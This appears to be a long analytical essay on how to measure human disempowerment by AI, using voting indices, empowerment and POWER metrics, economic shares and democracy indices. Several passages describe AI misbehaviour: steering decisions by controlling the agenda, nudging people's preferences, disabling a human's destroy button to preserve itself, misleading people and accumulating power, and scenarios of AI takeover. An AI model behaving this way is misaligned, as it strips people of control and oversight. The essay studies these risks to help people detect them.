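Whether AI systems would vote together is an empirical question. Copies of the same model that read the same papers probably would most of the time, while systems from rival developers might not. Humans can also form blocs. If the three humans facing a two-seat AI bloc always voted together, they would have all the power, so some of the power that humans appear to lose to AI systems is lost because they disagree with each other.

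The index also treats all combinations of votes as equally likely, which is rarely true of real boards. Its values always add up to 100%, so it can't distinguish a board that runs a country from a board whose decisions nobody carries out. It takes the list of voters as given, but a director who approves whatever an AI system recommends should arguably count as an AI seat. Deciding when to count a director that way requires the same judgement about effective control as the decision share does.

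Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human presence in decisive coalitions for areas such as democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure. The effect of such a minimum depends on its wording. In the board example, a rule that every decisive coalition must include at least one human would rule out the three-seat AI bloc but allow the two-seat bloc, which needs only one director's support. A stricter rule could also require that humans can pass a proposal without any AI system's consent. The board with a two-seat bloc meets this requirement too, because the three humans can pass a proposal if they all agree.

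### Agenda control

In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms. People may never learn what an AI system left out, because the excluded options are "just not there anymore". He thinks people would no longer be in charge once AI had shaped all the options in front of them.

The voting index can represent part of this. Suppose that five human directors vote by majority, but only on proposals that an AI system has put forward. The system has no seat, but no proposal can pass without it, so it acts as a sixth member with a veto. It is critical to all 16 decisive coalitions, and each director is critical to six. The total is 16 + 30 = 46, which gives the AI system 35% of the index and each director 13%. Counting only the vote would give each director 20% and the AI system 0%.

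Even this may understate the system's power, because it can steer the outcome without excluding any option. The three directors rank sites X, Y and Z differently. If they vote first between two sites and then between the winner and the remaining site, the site that enters last always wins. If Z is held back, X beats Y and then loses to Z, and if X is held back, Y beats Z and then loses to X. An AI system that only set the order of the votes could therefore choose the site, even though the minutes would record two fair majority decisions.

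Detecting agenda control requires knowing which options people did not see. For a sample of decisions, an organisation could ask a separate group of people to draw up their own shortlist, then see how often the directors preferred an option that was missing from the AI system's list. This would be expensive, and it would be less informative if the separate group also relied on AI to find options. Boudreaux suggests tracking trends that are easier to observe, such as override rates, how much time people have to decide, and whether an AI system handles one task or many.

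### Empowerment and POWER

Coalition measures need a list of members and a rule for combining their choices, which many parts of life do not have. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure for any agent that can act on its surroundings. It is the channel capacity between the agent's actions and the states that follow:

𝓔 = max *I*(*A*; *S*′)

Here *A* is the action and *S*′ is the later state. The mutual information *I*(*A*; *S*′) measures, in bits, how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. Someone with four buttons that reliably open four different doors has 2 bits of empowerment, because log₂ 4 = 2. If all four buttons open the same door, the person has 0 bits. If two buttons open two doors but each opens the wrong one 10% of the time, the person has about 0.53 bits,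 compared with 1 bit if the buttons were reliable.

POWER, which Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, measures how well an agent could do on average across many goals. A reward function *R*, which assigns a value to each state of the world, stands for a goal. For each of many randomly drawn reward functions, an analyst works out *V**(*s*), the total reward that an agent could collect from state *s* by acting as well as possible. Rewards count for less the later they arrive, by a factor γ per step. The measure is

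POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V**(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

where E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the value of the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the factor in front converts the total into an average per step. If an agent can move to any one of *k* permanent states, and the value of each is random between 0 and 1, its POWER is *k*/(*k* + 1). Two options give 0.67, and ten give 0.91. A single option gives 0.5, so an agent with no choice at all does not score zero. If the reward functions mostly favour comfort, a powerless person in a comfortable world could score close to 1.

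Both formulas describe one agent, so an analyst who wants a figure for a society has to decide how to combine individuals.

### A measure of human power

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) defines a measure that aggregates across individuals. Heitzig and Potham designed it as an objective for AI systems, but it can also describe a society. They build it in four stages.

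A goal *g* is a set of world states in which someone would have what they wanted. The person's capability *C*(*g*) is the probability of reaching the goal, discounted for delay. It depends on how the person would behave if they had that goal, so calculating it doesn't require knowing what they actually want. It also depends on what other people and the AI system do.

Individual power combines the capabilities for all possible goals:

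*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^ζ

The parameter ζ is greater than 1, which gives a higher score to people who can reliably bring about an outcome. Heitzig and Potham argue that 2 is a natural choice. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit, while someone who can choose between two coin tosses, and so has a 50% chance of reaching any of four outcomes, has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

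The next formula adds up people:

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*)

Each person contributes a penalty that shrinks as their power grows, and the parameter ξ controls how strongly the total depends on the least powerful. Finally, long-term power covers the future:

*L* = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ 2^(−η*P*ₜ))^ρ]

Here *P*ₜ is the population's power at time *t*, γ discounts later times, and η and ρ set the penalty for power that varies over time or is uncertain.

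*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) had already used the same kind of formula for an individual and the same sum over people, raised to a power greater than 1 and negated. The newer paper derives these forms from axioms. One axiom requires power to add up across unrelated activities, which leads to the logarithm. Another requires the total to rise when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one. A reader who rejects an axiom can see which part of the formula to change.

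### Buttons without labels

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests using formal measures such as POWER, but gives an example of how maximizing them could go wrong. If an AI system hands someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons, the person has not gained much power.

Suppose the remote has 1,024 buttons and each leads to a different world. Its owner has 10 bits of empowerment, because channel capacity depends on what the buttons do and not on what the owner knows. POWER is also close to its maximum, at 1,024/1,025, because it assumes that the owner acts as well as possible. The result of Heitzig and Potham's formula depends on whether the buttons are labelled. With labels, the owner can reach any world for certain and has 10 bits of individual power. Without labels, the owner has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the world they want, and with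 ζ = 2 the result falls to −10 bits. A negative value means that chance influences the outcome more than the person does.

The measure also accounts for people who understand their options but make mistakes. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β describes how reliably a person picks the right one. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best number is about 19, which gives the person 2.4 bits of power. Having 1,000 options gives the person −1.4 bits, because they would almost never pick the right one.

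This advantage depends on a good model of human behaviour. An analyst who overestimates how well people understand an AI system will also overestimate how much power those people have. Their understanding may be especially hard to judge when the systems run large parts of an economy.

### Unequal power

The simplest way to combine people's power is to add up their bits, but this can give a higher total when power is concentrated. A group in which one person has 10 bits and three have none totals 10 bits, while a group in which all four have 2 bits each totals 8. Heitzig and Potham's sum over people, with ξ = 1, ranks the equal group higher, giving it 0 bits and the unequal group about −1.6 bits.

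Their 2025 paper sets ξ = 1 to protect a person's last binary choice. With this value, reducing someone from 1 bit of power to 0 cannot be offset by giving any amount of power to one other person who already has at least 1 bit. But the newer paper's general result shows that this protection weakens as more people gain. Large gains for two people who each started with 1 bit can outweigh one person's loss. Protecting one person against gains by 8 billion others would require ξ to be about 33, and the least powerful person would then determine almost the entire score.

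In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested how helping one person affects another. They simulated a user, a bystander and an AI assistant on a 5×5 grid with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant to help the user, then compared the bystander's empowerment with its level when the assistant acted at random. They measured effective empowerment, a variant that uses the mutual information between people's actual actions and what happens three moves later, rather than the maximum over all the ways they could act.

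The bystander lost empowerment in between 27% and 96% of the layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and training. Some assistants blocked the bystander's path with boxes or stood on the square the bystander was trying to reach. The rate was 96% when the assistant tried to infer and serve the user's goals and could freeze the bystander for three moves. It was 27%, the lowest of all, when an assistant with the same abilities maximized the user's empowerment instead, so a more capable assistant was not always worse for the bystander.

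These rates count any decrease, however small, so they do not show how much bystanders lost, and some of the decreases could be due to random variation. The bystanders also never changed their behaviour in response, though real people might.

Yang and colleagues also tested, on 110 layouts, an assistant trained to maximize the sum of both people's empowerment, weighted equally. An assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of the layouts. The combined objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and had no significant effect on it in the rest. However, the user achieved significantly less. The researchers acknowledge that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise.

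### People whose wants have been shaped

People could also come to want only what an AI system already offers, and they would then report very high satisfaction in surveys. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) simulated a mild form of this. The AI system had data on how much a person initially valued each option, suggested the option it rated best and slightly nudged the person's choice. The person lost agency with this system but kept their range of actions with one that took future agency into account. The result depends on how the model represents nudges, so it illustrates a mechanism but does not show how common it is.

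Measures based on possible goals are partly protected against this problem. If ten outcomes are conceivable and an AI system allows only one, persuading everyone to want that outcome does not raise their score, because the other nine are still out of reach. The protection weakens if the list of goals comes from data about what people want. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive possible goals from language models trained on human writing, but if people's wants have been shaped, their writing might reflect that. They also consider weighting goals by an AI system's beliefs about what people actually want. In the example, persuasion could then raise the weight of the permitted goal from 10% to 100% and make people appear far more powerful.

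The result also depends on how an analyst divides up the goals. Suppose the future depends on three yes-or-no questions and an AI system settles all of them. If each complete set of answers is one goal, people can reach only one of the eight goals, so the formula gives them 0 bits. If each answer to each question is a separate goal, three of the six goals will be met whatever people do, so the formula gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, even though they have no influence. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the choice of goals can distort the measure or allow manipulation. As one alternative, they suggest treating every possible state of the world as its own goal.

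These measures don't capture whether people's wants are their own. Someone who has four working buttons, but whom an AI system has persuaded always to press the same one, still has 2 bits of empowerment. Their effective empowerment would be 0 bits, but so would that of someone who freely preferred that button. Telling these two people apart requires evidence about how they formed their preferences, like the evidence Sharma and colleagues looked for when they asked whether value judgements were authentic.

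### Power that depends on an AI system

Heitzig and Potham count what people can achieve with an AI system's help as part of their power. In one of their examples, a person has 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without it. The system controls whether a pause button and a destroy button work, and it tries to maximize long-term human power. It usually leaves the pause button working if the person is unlikely to press it often. But it disables the destroy button unless the chance of destruction is negligible, because the person would permanently lose the system's help if it were destroyed.

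The score can therefore be high even when people cannot get rid of the system that provides most of their power. This is a serious problem for a measure of permanent disempowerment, because the system might stop helping them. Heitzig and Potham suggest including in the model a small chance that the AI system stops working or becomes corrupted, which would lower the score of arrangements that make people too dependent on it. Setting that probability would require a separate judgement about how trustworthy the system is.

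They also expect that an AI system pursuing their measure might sometimes give people false beliefs about each other, if this helped them coordinate, and might gain more power for itself than it gave people.

### What a society-wide estimate would need

To apply the coalition measures to a whole society, an analyst would need to know its important choices, the rule for deciding each one, and the people or AI systems whose agreement counts in practice. The analyst would also need to know which of these people and systems vote together and which options never reached a vote. Laws and company statutes contain some of the rules, but finding the rest of this information would require investigation inside each institution.

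The power measures need a model that predicts what would happen if people acted differently, including how AI systems would respond. They also need a list of possible goals and a model of how people would pursue each one. Records of what people did are not enough, because the measures depend on what would have followed from actions nobody took.

No one appears to have published a society-wide estimate using any of these measures. RAND is still developing what Boudreaux calls agency audits, which would assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making. Heitzig and Potham tested their 2025 version with one simulated human and one robot. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the human's way, without information about where the human wanted to go. In their newer paper, they analyse simple examples mathematically and leave estimation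 in large settings to later work. Sharma and colleagues also deferred research on the structural cases in which AI narrows the range of actions open to people.

A cruder estimate may be feasible. Researchers could choose a few dozen questions about a society's direction, such as whether to close a class of data centres, and ask experts how likely each outcome would be if most people wanted it and tried to bring it about within five years. This method would rely on expert judgement instead of a model of the world, and the result would depend heavily on the choice of questions.

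### Scoring the test cases

The table below applies this idea to the test cases, using ten unrelated yes-or-no questions about civilization's direction. It treats each population as a single agent and assumes that people in case D get the answer they want 90% of the time. POWER is an average per question, and each answer has a random value between 0 and 1.

| Case | Who can settle a question | Empowerment | POWER | Human power (ζ = 2) |
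|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | AI systems | 0 bits | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| B, the twelve operators | The operators | 10 bits | 0.67 | 10 bits |
| B, everyone else | The operators | 0 bits | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| C | Humans on Earth, AI systems elsewhere | As today on Earth, 0 bits elsewhere | As today on Earth, 0.50 elsewhere | As today on Earth, 0 bits elsewhere |
| D | Humans, by reversing AI decisions | 5.3 bits | 0.63 | 7.0 bits |
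| E | Humans, once institutions recover | Falls, then recovers | Falls, then recovers | Falls, then recovers |

Unlike the decision share, all these measures distinguish case D from case A. People in D can still get either answer to most questions, even though AI systems make 95% of the decisions. Effective empowerment might not show the difference if people in D were so satisfied that they rarely intervened.

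Case B shows why an analyst should not treat all humans as one group. Every minimal coalition is human, so a composition metric that only compared humans with AI systems would show no problem. But the coalitions contain at most twelve people, and everyone else scores the same on the power measures as the people in case A.

Adding up individuals' empowerment would be a poor substitute for treating a population as one agent. In an electorate of 50 million people who vote independently and at random, one vote has about a 1 in 8,900 chance of deciding a two-party election, and each voter's empowerment is about nine billionths of a bit. Summed over all voters, this is less than half a bit, but together they control a full bit because they can choose either party. Heitzig and Potham note that their measure could instead cover the collective power of groups, but their main formula uses individuals.

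Cases A and E differ mainly in how long the loss lasts, and long-term power is the only measure that accounts for duration. Because it discounts later years, a permanent loss adds only about five and a half times as much to the sum inside the formula as an equally deep 20-year loss, with γ = 0.99 per year and η = ρ = 1.

In case E, the effect of the deaths on Heitzig and Potham's measure depends entirely on how the analyst treats the dead. Every living person adds a penalty to the sum, so if the sum covers only survivors, removing 1% of the population slightly raises humanity's power. If the 80 million dead stay in the sum with 0 bits each, and everyone else has 10 bits, humanity's power changes much more, falling by about 3.5 bits. Heitzig and Potham expect questions of population ethics to arise when people apply their measure on a very large scale.

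## Human shares of income, spending and ownership

Formal measures of power need a model of a whole society, which nobody has built. Economic shares are cruder, but governments already publish some of them every quarter. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several as warning signs. However, all these figures can change for reasons unrelated to control.

### Labour's share of income

Labour's share is workers' pay and benefits divided by the value of what an economy produces. For American businesses outside farming, it was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The decline continued into the third quarter, when the share was 1.6% (a little under one percentage point) lower than a year earlier,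 according to *Nonfarm Business Sector* on FRED, an online database of economic statistics.

Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* reports that employees received 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter, down from a peak of about 58% in 1970. This measure covers the whole economy and leaves out the income of unincorporated businesses, so it isn't directly comparable with the first. In both series, labour's share looks less stable than the 60% "for over a century" that Kulveit and colleagues took from another dataset.

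The most recent AI systems can explain little of this decline. FRED's yearly changes imply a share of about 53.8% in mid-2025, so about ten of the eleven points lost since 2000 were gone by then. The Hindustan Times article lists other causes, including cheaper computing, globalisation, weaker unions, lower taxes on capital and the growth of very productive "superstar" firms. Accounting also lowers the measured share, because many partners in law firms and hedge funds take their earnings as business profits, which the Commerce Department does not count as labour income. If they went back to drawing salaries, labour's share would rise without anyone gaining influence. AI may still contribute, because it can do some of the tasks that highly paid workers used to do.

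A standard model from growth theory shows when labour's share would collapse. In this model, the ratio of capital income to labour income is proportional to

(K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where K/L is capital per worker and σ measures how easily capital can replace labour. If σ is below 1, machines need people to run them, and accumulating more machines lowers capital's share. With σ = 0.5, doubling capital per worker turns a 40–60 split between capital and labour into 25–75. With σ = 2, ten doublings cut labour's share from 60% to under 5%. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argues that σ has been below 1 in the past and that full automation would push it above 1. He cites a review of 2,419 estimates, which supports him about the past, at least for the United States.

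Labour's share may therefore be a poor early warning. As long as people remain a bottleneck somewhere, it could even rise while AI takes over more tasks. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate a similar path for wages, which grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

Labour's share also differs from the human share of income, the figure used in the test cases, because people receive dividends, rent and pensions as well as wages. If people owned every robot, labour's share could be zero while the human share was 100%. National accounts have no line for income that belongs to an AI system, so the human share calculated from them would be 100% today and might stay there after the true share had fallen.

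### Three meanings of "AI share of GDP"

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP as a category separate from both labour and capital. They do not give a formula, and the phrase has at least three meanings.

The first is the income that companies earn by supplying AI services and hardware. An analyst would add up each supplier's value added rather than its sales, because a bank's payment for an AI service already includes the cost of the chips that run it. The second is output made without human labour, which is harder to compute because most output comes from people and machines together. Under a strict definition, the output of a factory with one remaining employee would not count at all. The third is spending that AI systems decide.

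Suppose a country has a GDP of $1,000 billion. Its AI suppliers earn $50 billion, fully automated businesses produce $300 billion of output, and AI systems choose $600 billion of purchases. The table shows what happens if AI prices halve and buyers keep the savings as profit, or if a new law requires a person to approve every purchase and statisticians count each approval as a human decision.

| Meaning | At first | AI prices halve | People approve every purchase |
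|---|---|---|---|
| Income of AI suppliers | 5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Output made without human labour | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Spending that AI systems decide | 60% | 60% | 0% |

The price cut halves the first figure without changing what AI does. The new law reduces the third to zero, although people may still approve whatever the systems suggest. Competition between AI suppliers would also make AI's share look smaller under the first meaning. Trammell describes a related effect. If some important goods still need human labour, the fraction of their budgets that people spend on AI could eventually level off or fall, however much AI produces.

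No official figure for any of the three appears to exist. *Tracking AI Influence* is a public website intended to collect indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and government. A rough proxy for the first meaning is the share of S&P 500 earnings that goes to information-technology companies, which is about 30% according to the Hindustan Times article, up from less than 20% before the pandemic. But these companies also sell many products that are not AI. The third meaning is the closest to control but the hardest to measure, because it raises the same questions about effective control as the decision share.

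### What people consume and what AI systems spend

The share of output that people consume shows how much of an economy serves them. The nearest official figure is consumer spending as a fraction of GDP, which is around 70% in the United States. Most of the rest is investment and government purchases. Kulveit and colleagues fear a future in which almost all economic activity goes into AI operations, such as building vast computing infrastructure for purposes that people do not share.

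An investment boom would lower the consumption share in the same way. A country that spends heavily on power stations for ten years consumes less of its output during that time, but its people may consume more afterwards. Trammell assumes that owners will eventually consume every dollar they invest. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would hold once AI systems command the resources. To tell whether an investment will eventually serve people, an analyst would have to trace what it is for, which is hard because a data centre that streams films looks much like one that serves no human purpose. Moving health care from private to public budgets would also lower consumer spending, although patients would receive the same treatment.

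A high consumption share does not prove that people are in control either. If AI assistants chose everything that households bought, people would still consume 70% of output.

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring unsupervised AI spending, again without giving a figure. One version would divide the payments that AI systems make without human approval by all payments. The result depends on what counts as approval. If a manager gives an AI system a budget of $1 million a month, she could be counted as approving all of the spending or none of it. Financial trading would also dominate the total. A program that turns over a $10 million portfolio 50 times a year spends $500 million, as much as an AI system that buys $500 million of medicines for hospitals. Counting only purchases of goods and services would fix this. Even then, a rule that made customers confirm each automatic bill payment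 would lower the figure but barely change how much control people have.

### Share and level

If total income grows by a factor *G* and people's share of it falls from 100% to *s*, their income changes by a factor of *s* × *G*. In case A, this is a fivefold rise (0.05 × 100). If total income grows 100-fold, any share above 1% would leave people richer than they are now. The factor of 100 could overstate how much people gain, because most of the growth might be in computing power, which does less for people than food or housing would.

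People's level of income matters most for things an economy can make more of, while their share of total income matters most for things in fixed supply. Suppose everyone, human or AI, spends 5% of their income on land, and land always goes to the highest bidder. In case A, AI systems outspend people by 19 to 1, so people end up with 5% of the land. They can buy five times as many manufactured goods as today, but have one twentieth as much land.

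Legal ownership could prevent this. If people owned all the land, they could refuse to sell the parts they needed. The rent on all that land would be 5% of the economy's income, which is all that people in case A receive. So two populations with the same 5% share could be in very different positions, depending on whether their income came from property they could withhold or from payments somebody else could stop.

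The human share of income separates case A, at 5%, from case D, at 60%, but income is not the reason the cases differ, because people in case D could still reverse decisions they disliked if they received only 5%. In case E, the share stays at 100% throughout because it does not measure deaths.

### Bargaining power

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a falling share matters because it weakens people's power to withhold their labour and spending. Strikes and boycotts achieve little if AI systems can do the work and most of the buying. Trammell describes a historical version of the argument, in which democracy spread because industrialisation gave economic power to large groups of workers. On that account, the masses would lose political power along with economic power once AI made their labour unnecessary, much as they might in states that no longer depend on their citizens' taxes.

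Income is only a rough guide to this kind of leverage. Wages reflect the value of a little more or less labour, whereas the force of a strike depends on what would stop if everybody walked out. Air traffic controllers earn a tiny fraction of national income but can ground every flight. People living on a generous basic income might receive half of GDP but have no labour to withhold. A better indicator might be how far output would fall if everyone stopped working for a month, although nobody could test this safely.

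One reply is that people who are rich enough do not need leverage. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an online post about the economy after artificial general intelligence, accepts that material comfort need not be the problem. It calculates that if American billionaires' wealth doubled 16 times, 1% of it given to people abroad would be worth $500,000 for every person on Earth. Those doublings would take four years if their wealth doubled every three months. Such a gift would end poverty, but its recipients would depend on the donors' goodwill and would gain no say in anything else.

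Trammell replies that power can come from the ability to destroy as well as from being needed for production. He thinks that with some imagination societies could keep this kind of power widely shared, with people having enough to get a say in laws but not enough to devastate the world. He compares it to exercise, which people once got from physical work and now get at the gym. He does not claim that this would happen by default. This kind of power would not appear in any economic share.

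### Ownership and control

The remaining reply is that people can live without bargaining power if they own the machines. The corresponding indicator is the share of all capital, by value, that people own directly or through funds and governments. This share is 100% today because AI systems cannot legally own property, and it would stay at 100% for as long as that law lasted, even if people lost control. If AI systems did own some assets, changes in the price of those assets would also change the share without changing anyone's powers.

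Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that owning all the capital at the start would not be enough. His main example is the landed aristocracy, which owned most capital before the Industrial Revolution and also controlled politics, yet lost its dominance within one or two centuries. He gives five reasons to expect the same for people in an AI economy:

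- The most valuable capital changes form. Factories overtook farmland, and whatever overtakes today's assets may be hard to predict.
- Investors cannot buy a slice of everything. Most growth comes from new firms, and no fund holds all of them.
- Value leaks. To capture all the gains, owners would have to charge each AI system the most it could pay. Landlords could do this with tenant farmers because they knew what a field would yield, but they did not know what a factory would earn.
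- Dilution compounds. If owners lose even 1% of value to newcomers in each round of growth, their share shrinks geometrically.
- Managers know more than owners. AI systems that run companies could exploit this far more than human managers do, so practical control might pass to them while people still held all the shares.

A simple model can test the fourth reason. Suppose that people own everything at first, that all capital earns the same return and everyone reinvests it, and that a fraction *ℓ* of the returns on the capital people own continuously goes to AI systems. Once total capital has grown by a factor *G*, people own *G*^(−*ℓ*) of it. In an economy 100 times today's size, they own 95% if *ℓ* is 1%, 63% if it is 10% and 10% if it is 50%. For their share to fall to the 5% of case A, *ℓ* would have to be about 65%.

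So the size of the leak matters much more than whether there is one. Millidge thinks established owners probably capture less than half of new value today, which would put *ℓ* above 50%. But the newcomers who gain the rest have all been human so far, so this is not evidence of how much would go to AI systems. That depends on whether AI systems can accumulate money at all, which is why Millidge wants to prevent AI populations that can support themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* presents an argument that implies *ℓ* = 0. If everyone has equally good AI investment advisers, all existing capital grows at the same rate and the distribution of wealth stays roughly fixed.

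A reader of the forum version of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* also objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the families who survived as nobles and omits those who lost their land to revolution or reform. In any case, the objection concerns how well off the heirs are in absolute terms, and Millidge agrees that their lives are probably no worse than if industrialisation had never happened. He claims only that they no longer run the country.

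A stronger objection concerns alignment, meaning whether AI systems reliably do what their owners want. If aligned systems can compete with unaligned ones, owners no longer know less than the systems that run their companies. They would be like aristocrats who owned a given percentage of the capital and also commanded the same percentage of industrialists and workers, all devoted to enriching them. This would remove most of the leak and the problem with managers, so the disagreement depends largely on whether such alignment is possible.

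Owners could lose their property even if the machines stayed loyal. Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, argues that owners with no army and no economic value would hold only "pieces of paper". A state at war could seize their factories by changing entries in a database, and the same AI systems would keep doing the same jobs. *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell, questions whether people should expect to keep their capital at all in a world where AI systems multiply without limit and can do all human work. The human ownership share would be 100% until the seizure, and would stay at 100% if a human government took the factories.

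### When a few people own everything

Alignment also protects only people who own something. Trammell reports that about 25% of Americans have no wealth or negative wealth, and that 42% owned no shares in 2022. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything, is about 0.75 for American wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

He expects full automation to widen these gaps. Rich people save more and can invest in private companies, which now hold 19% of US corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. New entrepreneurs sometimes overtake old fortunes today, but this would stop once the entrepreneurs were AI systems that somebody owned. The human share of ownership would stay the same throughout, and the result could be something like case B.

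Measures of concentration can show what the human share misses. A top share is the fraction that goes to the richest group, such as the top 1%. The Herfindahl index is the sum of everyone's squared shares:

*H* = Σ *s*ᵢ²

Its inverse, 1/*H*, is the number of equal holders who would produce the same concentration. The table compares case B with a world in which 80 million people, or 1% of humanity, own the systems. In both, the owners split 95% of income equally, and everyone else splits the remaining 5% equally.

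| Measure | Twelve owners (case B) | 80 million owners |
|---|---|---|
| Human share of income | 100% | 100% |
| Share of the top 1% | 95% | 95% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Herfindahl index | 0.075 | 0.00000001 |
| Equivalent number of equal holders | 13 | 89 million |

The first three measures hardly distinguish between a dozen rulers and a large upper class. Only the Herfindahl index does. Competition authorities multiply it by 10,000 and use it to judge markets with a handful of firms. Case B scores about 750 on that scale, which would be unremarkable for a market but is extraordinary for a world of eight billion people. If the twelve rulers always acted together, an analyst should count them as one holder, which raises the index from about 0.075 to 0.90 on its original scale.

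Measuring concentration among people cannot replace measuring the human share. In case A, the 5% that people receive could be divided equally among them, and an index that covered only people would then show perfect equality. The index has to include AI systems too, and the result then depends on whether a million copies of one model count as a million holders or as one.

### The share of all future resources

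Case C has to be measured over a longer period, because people there keep roughly what they have now. The natural measure is the resources that people will control over the whole future, divided by all the resources that anyone from Earth could ever reach. Millidge writes that humanity could live in abundance and still give up control of its "future lightcone", the region of space and time that anything leaving Earth can affect. He thinks that settling the galaxy would take hundreds of thousands of years, and that human political power on Earth might last much longer than human economic power.

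People in case C hold 1% of all resources. If the AI systems then expanded to hold ten times as many resources, the human share would fall to about 0.1%, even if nothing changed on Earth. The figure depends heavily on how far AI systems are likely to spread and on what counts as a resource, neither of which is settled.

Treating the other 99% as a loss also assumes that people would otherwise have had it. They have lost nearly all of it if they could have settled the galaxy with AI systems that obeyed them, but nothing if they would never have left the solar system without AI. Some people could accept the 1% figure and still not call the rest a loss in either case. One commenter on Millidge's post suggested that AI systems might deserve to control the future just as human children do, and *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* questions whether preventing human disempowerment should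 be the main goal.

The share also doesn't measure how secure people's holdings are. If only the AI systems' slight concern for humans protected Earth in case C, people would still hold 1%, but only for as long as that concern lasted.

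## Political power and its concentration in few hands

Property protects its owners only while a state enforces their rights, so people's economic position depends partly on who controls the state. Political scientists have measured political power for decades, but they designed their measures for governments run by humans.

### How V-Dem measures democracy

The largest dataset on democracy comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg. It covers 202 countries and territories and goes back to 1789. Some of its indicators record facts, such as whether a country has an elected parliament. For indicators that need judgement, such as how hard a government tries to censor the media, about five experts on the country independently choose a level, usually from 0 to 4.

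Experts disagree, partly because some are stricter than others. V-Dem's statistical model estimates the true level together with each expert's strictness and reliability. Suppose one expert gives a country a 3 and another gives it a 2. If the second expert also gave lower scores to imaginary countries that both of them rated, the model attributes part of the gap to strictness. The model gives less weight to less reliable experts and reports a margin of uncertainty for each estimate.

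Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *Methodology*, describe how V-Dem combines these estimates into indices from 0 to 1. The Electoral Democracy Index, *E*, has five components: elected officials (*o*), clean elections (*c*), freedom of association (*a*), suffrage (*s*) and freedom of expression (*x*). The formula is

*E* = ½(*o* × *c* × *a* × *s* × *x*) + ½(*o*/8 + *c*/4 + *a*/4 + *s*/8 + *x*/4)

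In the first half, a very low score on any one component pulls the product toward zero. The second half is a weighted average, so strength in one component can make up for weakness in another. The Liberal Democracy Index, which V-Dem uses most in its reports, adds a component *L* for the rule of law, civil liberties, and checks on the executive by courts and parliament:

LDI = 0.25*E*^1.585 + 0.25*L* + 0.5*E*^1.585 × *L*

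The exponent ensures that a country with *E* = 0.5 and a perfect *L* scores exactly 0.5.

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. The number of democracies could be from 74 to 95, because some countries are close to the dividing line. About 74% of the world's people live in autocracies, and only 7% live in liberal democracies. The Liberal Democracy Index has fallen to its 1978 level when weighted by population, but only to its 1995 level as a simple average across countries.

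The United States' score on V-Dem's index fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, and Congress's constraints on the president weakened most. The scores for elections barely changed because V-Dem reassesses them only in election years, so the 2025 figures still describe the 2024 vote. If AI systems took over a government between elections, the election scores would not reflect it until the next election.

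V-Dem, in *Download the data* (2026), warns against reading trends from scores in different editions of its dataset, because experts join, leave and revise their earlier ratings. Seraphine Maerz, a political scientist at the University of Melbourne, notes that V-Dem's experts do not record the facts behind their scores. She proposes having language models gather background information, with references, for experts to check. That could make the scores easier to verify, but a measure of human political power would then depend partly on information that AI systems had selected.

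None of the recent decline is evidence that AI has disempowered anyone. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) note in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* that many people expected AI-generated content to bring democracies down, but that it had so far been more or less irrelevant because democratic institutions faced so many other threats. The index is useful for detecting a loss of democracy, whatever the cause, but much less useful if democracy's outward forms survive.

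### Why the index could stay high in case A

In case A, people vote but elections change nothing. Suppose such a country still has fair counts, open debate and independent courts, and scores 0.95 on all five electoral components and on *L*. Its *E* would be 0.86 and its Liberal Democracy Index would be 0.81, slightly higher than the American score in 2023.

V-Dem's definition of electoral democracy requires elected officials to hold power in practice. If experts decided that these officials held none and the elected officials component fell to zero, both indices would drop to about 0.42. But Coppedge and colleagues acknowledge that a country can score highly on this component and on suffrage by meeting formal criteria, so they give each of the two half the weight of each other component in the average. The multiplied half of the formula would also fail to register the loss of power unless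 somebody first gave the elected officials component a low score.

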